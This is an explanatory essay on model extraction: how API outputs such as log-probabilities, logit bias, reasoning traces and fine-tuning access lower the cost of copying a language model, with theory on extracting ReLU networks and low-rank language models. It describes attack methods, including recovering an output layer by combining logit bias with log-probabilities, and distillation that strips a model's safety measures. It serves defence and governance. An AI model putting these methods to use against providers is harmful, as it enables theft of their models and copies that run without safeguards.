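# API access tiers and the cost of copying an AI model

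## What a model API reveals and what can be copied through it

Model extraction means using a machine-learning model's answers to recover its weights or imitate its behavior without the owner's permission. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it does. Companies that sell access to large language models usually keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send text to the model through an application programming interface (API), which returns the model's answer. They never receive the weights, but every answer depends on the weights and so carries some information about them.

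Research on copying models is older than chatbots. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveys more than 100 papers on model-copying attacks and defenses against them. One paper dates from 2005, but most appeared from 2016 onward. Many of the early targets were small classifiers, which pick one label from a short list. The provider of a language model has more to decide, because the API can return text alone or add several kinds of numerical detail and control. Customers have ordinary uses for all of these, but each can also change the cost of copying the model.

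### From prompt to token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) writes the computation as f(p) = softmax(W · g(p)). The prompt is p, and g is nearly the whole network, which turns the prompt into a list of numbers called the internal state. W is the output layer, a matrix with one row for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the internal state by W gives each possible next token a raw score, called its logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The system then draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

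Suppose a toy model has a three-token vocabulary and an internal state of two numbers, and the prompt "The cat sat on the" produces the state (2, 1).

| Token | Row of the output layer | Logit | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.705 | −0.35 |
| sofa | (0.5, 1) | 2 | 0.259 | −1.35 |
| moon | (0.5, −1) | 0 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

The logit for "mat" is 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3. Raising e to each of the three logits gives about 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5. The probability of "mat" is 20.1 divided by 28.5, or 0.705, so the model will continue with "mat" about seven times in ten.

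### What each kind of access adds

A customer with text access receives one word, such as "mat", with no probability attached. Researchers call this a hard label. It reveals very little about the logits, since logits of 9, 1 and 1 would usually produce the same word. The customer can estimate the probabilities by repeating the request, but the estimates improve slowly. In 1,000 replies, "moon" would appear about 35 times, give or take 6.

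Log-probabilities supply that detail in a single reply. The log-probabilities of "mat" and "sofa", −0.35 and −1.35, differ by exactly as much as their logits do. Only the logits' common level is missing, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Logits of 13, 12 and 10, for example, would give the same probabilities. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for its chat interface, a customer can request log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, although support for such settings varies by model. Even a short list can carry a good deal of the internal state. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that small classifiers trained on what a standard API exposes predicted, better than chance, features of the input that the question had not asked about. As few as 100 examples were enough. This copies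 nothing by itself, since a customer normally knows the input already, but it shows that the list contains more information than a ranking of words.

Full logits would reveal information about the model's weights. The toy model computes three logits from only two numbers, so whatever the prompt, three times the logit of "sofa" plus the logit of "moon" equals twice the logit of "mat" (here, 6 + 0 = 6). This rule comes from the output layer alone, and anyone who collected full logits for a few prompts could find it. Real models also compute more logits than they have numbers in their internal state. Carlini and colleagues cite Meta's LLaMA models, which have internal states of 4,096 to 8,192 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) uses this constraint to infer undisclosed facts about commercial models. Carlini and colleagues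 knew of no production API that returned full logits.

Logit bias lets a customer add a number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax; OpenAI allows values from −100 to 100. Developers use it to ban words or to force an answer into a fixed format. For example, if the token "moon" has a probability of 3.5 percent, adding 4 to its logit raises that to about 67 percent. An API that reports a log-probability only for the most likely token would then report one for "moon", which it would not do without the bias. Reporting only a few log-probabilities therefore hides much less when customers can also set a bias. Carlini and colleagues used log-probabilities and logit bias together to recover the output layer of some commercial models.

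An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, which some APIs return for search and comparison. The nearest thing in the toy model is the internal state (2, 1) itself, seen directly instead of through the output layer and the softmax, though providers often serve embeddings from separate models built for the purpose. (Carlini and colleagues call the output layer the "embedding projection layer", which is a different thing from an embedding service.)

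A reasoning trace is the text that a model writes while working on a problem, before its final answer. It consists of more hard labels, so it adds no numerical precision about any one token, but it lets a student model train on the worked steps as well as the result. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*, a think tank policy paper, lists both the steps and the result as material for copying a model. The OpenAI chat interface counts reasoning tokens separately from visible output.

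With fine-tuning access, the provider trains its model further on a customer's data and keeps the resulting weights on its own servers. The customer can influence the weights and compare the model's answers before and after training. A customer who supplied many sentences ending in "moon" could see the word's log-probability rise from −3.35 and learn how the model responds to training, which ordinary queries would not reveal.

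Someone who has the model's weights has nothing left to extract. They have the output layer and everything that turned the prompt into (2, 1), and they can run the model without limits or retrain it to remove its safeguards.

### Reconstruction and behavioral copying

Copies differ in how closely they must match the original. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, set out three goals for someone copying a classifier:

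- Functional equivalence: the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input.
- Fidelity: the copy agrees with the target as often as possible on inputs from a chosen distribution. Jagielski and colleagues measure the share of inputs on which the two give the same label.
- Task accuracy: the copy gives the correct label as often as possible, whatever label the target gives.

*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) measures a copy's fidelity against the target's labels and its accuracy against the dataset's true labels. When the target is wrong, a copy must repeat the mistake to be faithful and correct it to be accurate. Papers use these terms inconsistently, though. Carlini and colleagues use "fidelity" for agreement on all inputs, and Oliynyk and colleagues list "extraction accuracy" among the names that other papers give to fidelity.

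Recovering the exact weights is not on the list because, for many networks, querying the model cannot determine them. Jagielski and colleagues note that in a common type of network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves every answer unchanged. Reconstruction therefore means trying to recover either the weights, as far as answers can determine them, or a functionally identical model. Behavioral copying means trying to achieve similar performance on chosen tasks.

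One of their experiments produced a copy that performed about as well as its target, a model that read digits in photographs of house numbers. The copier had the target's roughly 73,000 training images without the labels, and used the target to label 4,000 of them. The copy scored 97.07 percent on test images, against the target's 97.36. It is a full substitute for reading digits but not a reconstruction of the target, because the two disagreed on 2.4 percent of the test images and the copy's weights don't reveal the target's.

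Knowing more about the target's training does not close such a gap. On a dataset of clothing pictures, Jagielski and colleagues gave the copier the target's training inputs, random starting point and data order. Agreement between the copy and the target peaked at 93.7 percent on test images and was 65.7 percent on random noise. They attribute the remaining disagreement to small irregularities in how graphics processors compute. Agreement varies by dataset, and was 97.6 percent on house numbers, but separately trained networks generally diverge.

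A recovered output layer, by contrast, contains real parameters but can't answer prompts. Someone who had the toy model's three rows of weights would still lack the part that turns a prompt into (2, 1). Fidelity and accuracy are therefore both undefined for the recovered layer. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the output layer has 4,096 × 32,000 entries, or about 131 million numbers, which is under 2 percent of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw "no immediate practical consequences" of learning this layer and no obvious way to extend their method to the next one. They still thought it worth protecting, because its width hints at the model's total size and knowing the layer might help other attacks.

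### Authorized and unauthorized distillation

Behavioral copying of language models is mostly done by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In the original technical sense, the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. *The distillation panic*, from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes a looser everyday sense, in which a stronger model's outputs are used to train a smaller one. Learning from probabilities requires an API that returns them, while the everyday kind needs only text.

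The same article calls distillation an industry standard. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, cites making smaller versions of flagship models and versions for specialized fields as authorized uses. OpenAI lets customers store replies for use in its distillation product. Distillation is legitimate when the teacher's owner does it or permits it, and unauthorized when someone trains a student in breach of the provider's terms. IAPS defines unauthorized distillation the same way but adds the intent to extract capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum worries that such a student can acquire a model's abilities without its safety measures.

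People disagree about how serious the breach is. In April 2026 the White House warned of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by Chinese entities, while LawAI, a legal research institute, objects that discussions of distillation often assume it is theft. In practice, a provider cannot tell from a single request what it is for or whether that use is permitted.

### Three costs

Copying a model through an API takes requests, money and time. In learning theory, the number of requests needed to learn a model to a stated accuracy is called query complexity. The provider charges for tokens sent and received. Copying takes time because rate limits cap how much a customer may send per minute or per day.

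The cost of copying a model through its API used to be nearly proportional to the number of requests. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2019) treated extraction as a learning problem at a time when Amazon charged a flat $0.0001 per online prediction, so halving the requests halved the bill. Language-model providers charge by the token, and one long request can cost more than many short ones. Carlini and colleagues therefore measure token cost separately from query cost, which they tie to how long the attack takes. They note that some attacks finish sooner by spending more on tokens.

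If a hypothetical service charges $1 per million tokens and allows 500 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute, a million requests of 100 tokens each cost $100 and take about 33 hours. Raising the request limit tenfold would leave the bill at $100 but cut the time to about 11 hours, because the token limit would then be the constraint. These figures leave out the computing power and labor needed to train a student model afterward, which can make up most of the cost of behavioral copying.

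According to its guide to rate limits, OpenAI has three paid "usage tiers", Build, Launch and Grow, and moves customers up automatically as they buy more credit. Higher usage tiers generally raise speed and do not determine which models a customer may use. An access tier, by contrast, is a set of outputs and controls that a provider offers to one class of customer on stated conditions.

### Structured access and the case for tiers

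In AI governance, the idea behind access tiers is called structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, defines it as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, which a developer builds by technical and often bureaucratic means. It aims to prevent harmful use and to stop the user from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane's argument starts from the fact that a model is both a file that people can copy and a tool that people can use. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information needed to build another. Through an API, the developer can also monitor use, change the rules and cut off a customer. Once the file is out, the developer cannot recall it or control who receives it next.

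Extraction undermines this separation because people can use the tool to obtain the information needed to copy it, and the copy runs without the original's controls on who may use it and for what. Shevlane already proposed request quotas to limit copying, along with different tiers of access for different types of actor. Trusted researchers would get deeper access if they agreed not to share information that would help someone reproduce the model.

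Dividing access into tiers makes sense because customers need different things. A company building a help-desk assistant can manage with text alone. A researcher who studies whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy wants log-probabilities, and a hospital adapting a model to its own notes may want fine-tuning. A provider with a single interface must either offer all of this to every anonymous account or withhold it from people with good uses for it. Tiers let the provider attach identity checks, contracts or lower quotas to the outputs that make copying cheaper. They also leave the provider to decide who gets what access. Shevlane acknowledges the objection that this concentrates power in developers, and suggests that governments or independent bodies could set the standards.

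### Theft of weights by intrusion

Access tiers control only what a model reveals through its API. A RAND study (2024) of how to secure model weights, which drew on interviews with 32 experts, lists 38 ways to steal them, in nine categories. Only two, model extraction and model distillation, work by learning from the model's answers. The others include stolen passwords, unpatched software, compromised suppliers, bribed employees and physical break-ins. An intruder who copies the file gets the exact weights without paying for requests or facing a rate limit. Withholding log-probabilities does not stop this kind of theft. To reduce the risk, RAND recommends measures such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and authorizing fewer people to access them.

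It is uncertain whether an attacker could infer a model's weights from its API answers. RAND's interviewees gave views ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible", and most agreed that there was substantial uncertainty about AI-specific attacks. In prompt-triggered code execution, which is also on the list, an attacker sends text through the API that causes the surrounding software to run unauthorized commands. This attack exploits a flaw in the software, so the remedy is to secure that software, whichever outputs the customer's tier includes.

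## When queries are enough to learn a model

Learning theorists studied how to identify an unknown function from its values at chosen inputs long before companies sold access to models. Chandrasekaran and colleagues pointed out that model extraction is much the same problem, and wrote a definition that lets researchers apply results from one field to the other.

Suppose a provider holds a model f*, which belongs to a publicly known class of functions F, such as all linear models with ten inputs. The attacker knows F but not which member of it the provider holds. They send an input, receive the model's output, choose the next input in light of it, and after at most q queries put forward their own candidate, f̂. An error function fixed in advance measures how far f̂ is from f*. The attacker has an ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ if, for every f* in F,

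Pr[Err(f̂) ≤ ε] ≥ γ

where the probability comes from the attacker's own random choices. An attack that uses 1,000 queries and gets within 1 percent error nine times in ten has q = 1,000, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9.

The error function determines what counts as success. An attacker trying to reconstruct the model could measure the distance between the two sets of weights, while one trying to copy its behavior would measure mistakes on a chosen task. The definition requires the attack to work on every model in F, so one hard-to-learn model can invalidate a guarantee, but it doesn't limit how much computation the attacker does between queries.

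### From linear models to yes-or-no answers

A linear model with d inputs computes f(x) = a₀ + a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d, so it has d + 1 unknown numbers. Each query gives one equation in those unknowns. Chandrasekaran and colleagues use linear models as their example of a class that is easy to extract, because d + 1 queries recover the model exactly, with error 0 and confidence 1, as long as no query is redundant.

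A hypothetical linear model prices an apartment, in thousands of dollars, from its floor area and number of rooms. It returns 50 for an area of 0 and no rooms, 53 for an area of 1 and no rooms, and 60 for an area of 0 and one room. The model must then be 50 + 3 × area + 10 × rooms. Three queries are enough to learn this two-input model, and a fourth would add no information.

Models that return only yes or no are harder to copy, but choosing the inputs still helps a great deal. For example, a classifier might return yes for every number above a hidden cutoff between 0 and 1. Locating the cutoff to within 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 labeled examples if they are drawn at random. Someone who can choose the inputs needs only 10 queries, repeatedly testing the midpoint of the remaining range. Each query halves that range, so 10 queries shrink it by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

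The same reduction in queries applies to linear classifiers with d inputs. The standard bound for random examples grows roughly as d/ε, whereas an earlier algorithm that makes up its own inputs needed about 2d log(1/ε) queries in experiments. When Chandrasekaran and colleagues tried this approach, $0.09 worth of queries at Amazon's prices was enough to extract most of the linear classifiers they tested.

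They also observe that any algorithm that learns a class of functions by inventing its own queries is an extraction attack on that class, with the same number of queries. Decades of theory about such algorithms therefore apply to extraction. Kushilevitz and Mansour had shown long before that a learner can recover Boolean decision trees with a number of queries polynomial in the number of inputs, the size of the tree and 1/ε. "Polynomial" means that the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of those quantities.

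### Neural networks that return numbers

Most theorems about extracting neural networks concern ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and replaces any negative result with zero. A network with one hidden layer of k such neurons computes

M(x) = Σⱼ uⱼ · max(wⱼ · x + bⱼ, 0)

Each neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and is linear on the other. The network is therefore linear within each of many regions, and its slope changes only at a neuron's boundary. Inside a single region, d + 1 queries recover the local formula, as they did for the apartment model. The hard part is finding where the regions meet and which neuron causes each change in slope.

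Milli and colleagues (2019) and Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021) gave polynomial-time results for one hidden layer. Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, removed some of the earlier restrictions and reached a second hidden layer. (Papers in this area usually count the output layer too, hence "three-layer".)

| Result | Hidden layers | What the learner gets | Main conditions |
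|---|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | One | Exact parameters | The neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent, so there are no more neurons than inputs |
| Chen, Klivans and Meka | One | An approximation | Inputs follow a Gaussian distribution; no conditions on the weights |
| Daniely and Granot | One | A network that agrees on every input | General position; any number of neurons |
| Daniely and Granot | Two | A network that agrees on every input | General position; no more first-layer neurons than inputs; the output always responds to a change in any first-layer neuron |

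"General position" rules out coincidences, such as two creases too close together to tell apart. The condition is mild because the networks that violate it altogether have zero volume among all possible networks, and a tiny random change to every weight almost certainly makes a network satisfy it well enough for the polynomial bound to hold. The last condition in the table holds for most networks whose second layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

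For a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of k neurons, Daniely and Granot's bound on queries is O(k log(1/δ) + kd), where δ measures how far the network is from a troublesome coincidence. Unless the first term dominates, the bound grows in proportion to the number of parameters, which is k(d + 2). A network with 784 inputs and 128 hidden neurons has about 100,000 parameters, so the bound is about 100,000 queries times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

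The theorem assumes that the attacker can submit any list of real numbers and read the output exactly. Neither assumption holds for a customer of a language model, who sends tokens and receives rounded numbers or no numbers at all. Two hidden layers is also very shallow by modern standards.

### Neural networks that return only labels

With a hard label, the attacker can't see the slope change. In a two-class problem, each answer gives one bit, and the attacker can see only when the label flips, for example from "dog" to "car".

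*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by what the model returns: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, several top labels with probabilities, all the probabilities, or the raw logits. Most earlier attacks on deep networks assumed raw logits, and the best of them needed 64-bit precision. The label-only problem goes back to 1991, when Eric Baum gave a polynomial-time learning method for networks of up to four neurons. Two years later, Blum and Rivest showed that the choice of inputs matters a great deal, because if an adversary picks the examples, even deciding whether a network of three threshold neurons fits them is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

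Chen and colleagues (2024) developed the first modern label-only attack on deep networks. It used a polynomial number of queries but exponential computing time, and they tested it on networks with at most four hidden neurons. Carlini and colleagues developed an attack that needs only polynomial queries and polynomial time. The surface that separates "dog" from "car" is flat except where it crosses a neuron's boundary and bends. They showed that the shape of this surface is generally enough to determine all the weights, up to changes that don't affect the labels. Their main test was on a network with 935,370 parameters and 832 neurons in four hidden layers, trained on a set of small color photographs called CIFAR-10. The earlier attack would have needed about 2²⁵⁶ steps on this network. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged exceptions, such as a neuron that has no effect on where the labels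 change, but thought them unlikely in normally trained networks.

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) found in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that a related exception becomes common as networks get deeper. The 2024 method requires the attacker to observe each neuron switching between on and off. If a neuron switches off for only one random input in a million, an attacker limited to 10,000 queries will probably never see this. Because a neuron that is almost always on feeds every later layer, an attacker who misses it carries an error into everything they recover afterward. Missing a neuron that is always off does no harm, since it contributes nothing to the output.

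Ito and colleagues trained networks with 20 layers, mostly 256 neurons wide, on images of handwritten digits and of clothing. In each layer they looked for the neuron least likely to be on and the one least likely to be off. Those probabilities shrank exponentially with depth. The method's rate of finding useful points for a neuron was proportional to how often the neuron switched. Together, these findings imply that the number of queries needed grows exponentially with depth.

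This is a measurement of one method on two simple datasets, so it doesn't prove that every label-only attack must take exponentially many queries. The same paper offers a workaround that uses the next layer to infer the effect of the neurons that almost never switch. The resulting model may differ from the original, but only on the exponentially rare inputs that switch one of those neurons.

Ito, Miura and Todo went further in September 2026 with *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, which carried out the whole attack on trained networks from labels alone. They note that the 2024 test on trained networks was not fully black-box, because the step that works out on which side of its boundary each neuron is active had read the network's internal values directly. A later version of the 2024 paper did include a fully black-box run, but on an artificial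 network whose weights did not come from training. Ito and colleagues replaced the step that read internal values with one that needs no dedicated queries. Their target networks had four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the copies gave the same label as the original more than 98 percent of the time.

With 28 × 28 images as input, such networks have roughly 14,000 parameters, about one-seventieth of the 2024 target. The researchers measured agreement on 100,000 random-noise inputs, so the figure does not directly show how accurate the copies are on digits or clothing. Still, they reconstructed trained deep networks from labels alone, at a small scale, where previously there was only a theorem with an optimistic assumption.

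### Learning a language model from its continuations

These methods depend on changing an input by tiny amounts, which is impossible with a text prompt. Theorists who study language models have mostly ignored the network and treated the model as a probability distribution over token sequences. A copy succeeds if it produces nearly the same distribution, even if its internals differ.

Liu and Moitra (2024) prove in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* that queries can be enough to learn a model, even with the equivalent of text access. The learner chooses a prompt and receives a random continuation, without any probabilities. Whether this is enough depends on a property of the model called rank.

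A model's distribution over text can be written as a table with a row for every possible prompt of a given length and a column for every possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that prompt. The rank of the table is the number of rows needed to build all the others by adding multiples of them together. For example, suppose there are only two continuations, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 after prompt A, 0.2 and 0.8 after prompt B, and 0.5 and 0.5 after prompt C. Row C is half of row A plus half of row B, so the rank is 2. A distribution has rank S if the table has rank at most S wherever the sequence is split into prompt and continuation.

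Liu and Moitra's theorem covers every distribution of rank S over sequences of T tokens from a vocabulary of size O. An algorithm can produce a copy within distance η of the original, with probability at least 1 − η, using a number of queries and a running time polynomial in S, O, T and 1/η. The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions. At η = 0.01, the probability of any kind of output differs by at most one percentage point between the two models. The learner can then generate as much text as they like from the copy without further queries.

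Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang introduced this setting and solved it for distributions that met an extra condition. Liu and Moitra removed the condition. Much of the difficulty was that small errors compound as a copy generates one token after another, and can grow exponentially with the length of the text.

The theorem includes hidden Markov models, an older kind of language model that moves at random among a fixed set of hidden states and emits a token from each. One with S hidden states has rank at most S. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) points out that if someone samples a reasonable number of prompts for a modern language model, the continuations hardly overlap. For example, text that continues a bread recipe almost never continues a legal contract. Each new prompt then adds a row that no combination of the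 others can reproduce, so the rank keeps growing with the number of prompts. A bound polynomial in S is of little use to an attacker when S is astronomically large.

### Why rank changes when measured in logits

Golowich and colleagues therefore measure rank in logits. They take the log-probability of each possible next token and subtract the average over the whole vocabulary. This removes any constant added to all the logits, which can't be recovered from the probabilities because it doesn't change them. The toy model's logits of 3, 2 and 0 become 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67.

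The table again has a row for every prompt h, but each column now pairs some further text f with a possible next token z. Each entry is the centered logit of z after the model has read h followed by f. A model has logit rank d if the table has rank at most d for any choice of prompts and further texts.

A model's probability table can have a much higher rank than its logit table. Suppose a model reads ten random bits and then copies them, getting each bit right with probability 0.9. Each of the 1,024 possible prompts favors a different continuation, and no row of the probability table is a linear combination of the others, so the table's rank is 1,024. In the logit table, the entry for the next bit depends only on the prompt bit being copied, and is about +1.1 if the token matches that bit and −1.1 if it does not. Ten numbers are enough to describe any row, so the logit rank is 10. With 20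 bits, the rank would be about a million for the probability table and 20 for the logit table. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply while their logarithms add, so a long series of simple choices can produce a high rank in the first table and a low rank in the second.

The narrow output layer described earlier limits how many independent rows there can be for any one further text f, but the total across many different texts could still be enormous, so the layer does not guarantee a low logit rank. An earlier paper by the same three researchers found empirically that many language models come close to a low logit rank anyway. It also shows that this structure is equivalent to a model that carries d numbers from one token to the next, updates them by a matrix that depends on the token it has just produced, and computes its next logits as a linear function of those numbers.

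### Learning from logit queries

Golowich and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can learn any model that is close enough to logit rank d. The algorithm may submit any text and receives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens. It produces a distribution that it can sample from efficiently. The total variation distance between this distribution and the original is bounded by a polynomial in the approximation error, the rank, the vocabulary size and the sequence length.

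This takes much richer access than Liu and Moitra's theorem. Logits carry information about very unlikely tokens that sampled text can't reveal. Suppose two tokens have logits of 40 and 0 after one prompt, and 40 and 20 after another. A million samples from either would almost certainly consist of the first token alone. But dividing both pairs by 40 gives the first token a probability of 73 percent after the first prompt and 62 percent after the second. The algorithm builds new predictions by adding and scaling logits, so differences that don't show up in samples can affect those predictions. Golowich and colleagues give this as a reason why methods based on samples fail in their setting, but they do not prove that no text-only method could work.

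Commercial services offer less than the theorem assumes: even OpenAI's 20 log-probabilities per position fall far short of a full vocabulary.

Both language-model theorems also define a successful copy narrowly, by its distance from the original model over the text that the original tends to produce from scratch. Many customers' prompts may be text that the original would hardly ever generate. Such prompts contribute almost nothing to that distance, so a copy could pass the test and still respond badly to them.

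### The gap between the theorem and real models

No real model has an exactly low logit rank, so the theorem depends on how good the approximation is. Golowich and colleagues tested this on OLMo2-1b, an openly available language model with about a billion parameters. They generated 4,000 prompts and 4,000 further texts of up to 20 tokens each, computed the logit table, and measured how closely tables of rank 5 to 500 could match it. The average error was nearly the same when they used only part of the table, which suggests the pattern would hold for far more text than they could test.

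The error fell slowly as the allowed rank d rose, roughly in proportion to d^−0.1. Raising the rank from 5 to 500 divides the error by only about 1.6, and halving the error would take a rank about 1,000 times as high.

The theorem requires the error at rank d to be at most 1/d^C for a sufficiently large constant C. Raising the rank moves the model further from meeting this requirement, because the permitted error shrinks faster than the actual error. At the measured rate, each tenfold increase in rank divides the actual error by about 1.26, while the permitted error would be divided by 10 even if C were only 1.

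Golowich and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They describe their result as a starting point, and they believe it is the first end-to-end learning guarantee for a plausible abstraction of modern language models. That description seems fair. Unlike hidden Markov models, their assumption takes its form from real measurements, although the measured numbers do not fit it.

They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a very small model that writes children's stories. At rank 4,000, the copy produced readable text with some mistakes, such as a baby bear that "still soundly looked down the newspaper". This is an encouraging demonstration of the idea, but it is far from copying a commercial model's abilities.

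### Noisy parity

Golowich and colleagues use a problem called noisy parity, or learning parity with noise (LPN), to explain why the learner needs queries even when a model's ordinary output is plentiful. Someone picks a secret string of n bits. Each example consists of n random bits and a label. The label is 1 if the example has an odd number of 1s at the positions where the secret has a 1, and 0 otherwise. Random noise then flips some fraction of the labels. The task is to find the secret from these examples.

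If the secret is 1010, it marks the first and third positions. The example 1110 has two 1s in those positions, so its label is 0, and 1001 has one, so its label is 1. Without noise, n independent examples give n equations that can be solved for the secret with routine algebra, much as with the linear model. This method fails when the labels are noisy. With a 200-bit secret and a 10 percent error rate, the chance that 200 given equations are all correct is below one in a billion, and the learner isn't told which ones are wrong.

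A language model could produce exactly these examples by outputting 200 random bits followed by the noisy label. It only has to store whether its count so far is odd or even, and a logit rank of 2 is enough for that. So if noisy parity is hard to learn, even some of the simplest models in Golowich and colleagues' framework are hard to learn from random output.

The same model is easy to learn with queries. The learner submits a string with a single 1 in the first position and looks at the probabilities of the two labels. If label 1 has a probability of 90 percent, the secret marks that position, and if it has 10 percent, it does not. Two hundred such queries, one for each position, reveal the whole secret. A customer who sees only sampled labels can repeat each query and take the majority label, as long as the model draws fresh noise each time. Unlike a collection of the model's published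 text, an API lets customers choose their queries and repeat them.

### Whether the hardness assumptions still hold

Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses a precise form of the standard assumption, under which no randomized polynomial-time algorithm finds a long enough random secret with constant probability. There are faster methods than trying every secret, including one that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. Its running time is subexponential, meaning that it grows more slowly than an exponential but faster than any polynomial. *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) notes that a known reduction extends this approach to certain adversarial kinds of noise. These algorithms don't contradict the assumption, which rules out only polynomial-time ones.

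*Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, September 2026) still described the hardness of learning parity with noise (LPN) as a foundational assumption in cryptography. The paper also called it a central open question whether the hardness of typical instances can be proved from the hardness of the worst ones. Without such a proof, the main support for the assumption is that people have tried to solve the problem and failed.

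That kind of evidence needs rechecking now that AI systems also work on such problems. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic released four papers on lattice problems, the basis of newer encryption standards, with results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one paper describes new attacks for a future quantum computer, which pose no immediate threat, and that the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. Lattice problems resemble noisy parity in form, but a result about one does not automatically carry over to the other. The results therefore neither break noisy parity nor confirm that it is safe, and whether it remained unbroken through the autumn is still an open question.

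### When choosing the inputs does not help

Noisy parity is hard to learn from random examples and easy with queries, but some other problems stay hard even when the learner has both. Angluin and Kharitonov proved this in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* (1995) for several classes, including Boolean formulas and nondeterministic finite automata (simple machines that read a string and may have several possible moves at each step). Under standard cryptographic assumptions, such as the difficulty of inverting RSA encryption, no polynomial-time learner can reliably predict the values of every function in these classes, even if it can query any input.

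They have a second result about formulas in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of alternatives such as "A and B, or C and not D". If sufficiently strong one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse), queries don't affect whether a learner can efficiently predict these formulas on arbitrary distributions of inputs. This is because one can use digital signatures to design a target that responds informatively only to inputs with a valid signature. The learner sees signed examples but cannot forge new ones, so it learns nothing from querying inputs it makes up.

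RSA was also the subject of rumors in November 2026. According to Martin, claims on social media that someone had broken it were false.

The theorems about low-rank models are compatible with Angluin and Kharitonov's because they apply to models with a particular structure, while Angluin and Kharitonov's apply to classes broad enough to hide a cryptographic secret. A large language model could in principle contain such a secret in its weights, and then no efficient learner could copy that part of its behavior. But customers who want to copy a model mostly want its coding or translation skills, and a proof that one hidden function is hard to learn doesn't show that those skills are hard to copy.

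### What "polynomial" and "hard" tell a provider

A polynomial bound describes how the attacker's cost grows with the model's size. If the cost grows as the cube of the size, doubling the size multiplies the cost by eight. This is a weaker defense than a cost that doubles with every neuron added, so a provider whose model meets a theorem's conditions should not rely on size alone to protect it.

The bound in Liu and Moitra's theorem is polynomial in the vocabulary size, among other things, but the theorem's statement does not fix the power, so the bound does not give the cost. The hypothetical service from the previous section charges $1 per million tokens and allows 500 requests a minute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 100 tokens per request, if the number of requests were the square of the vocabulary size, they would cost about $100,000 and take nearly four years on one account.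 If it were the cube, which is also polynomial, they would cost over $3 billion. The type of access matters just as much, since a theorem about full logits does not establish that someone with 20 log-probabilities, or with text alone, can do the same.

"Hard," too, usually means only that, under some assumption, no polynomial-time method works for every member of a class once the members are large enough. A particular model may still be easy to learn because it is one of the easy members or because it is small. For example, a 20-bit noisy-parity secret has only about a million possible values, and a laptop can test them all against a modest set of examples.

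Hardness results also tend to assume a learner who starts with nothing and must match the target closely. Someone making a behavioral copy may already have a capable model and plenty of data, and may want to copy only one task. As with the house-number classifier, a few thousand of the original's answers may be enough, without access to its weights.

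## How much probabilities reduce the number of answers needed

An API answer that includes probabilities contains more information than text alone, so someone copying the model should need fewer answers. *Towards the Fundamental Limits of Knowledge Transfer over Finite Domains* (Zhao and Zhu, 2023) calculates the reduction for an idealized teacher. The teacher receives one of S possible inputs and replies with one of A possible labels, drawn at random from a probability distribution that depends on the input. The student collects n answers and tries to reproduce all the distributions.

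Zhao and Zhu compare three kinds of access and match each to an OpenAI model:

- Hard labels: the student sees the input and the label drawn. In 2023, the chat interface for GPT-4 returned only text.
- Sampled-label probabilities: the student also sees how probable the drawn label was. An earlier interface for GPT-3 returned this for every token it generated.
- Full distributions: the student sees the probabilities of all A labels. Anyone could compute these for GPT-2, because OpenAI had released its weights.

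An API that lists the 20 most likely tokens at each position falls between a sampled-label probability and a full distribution.

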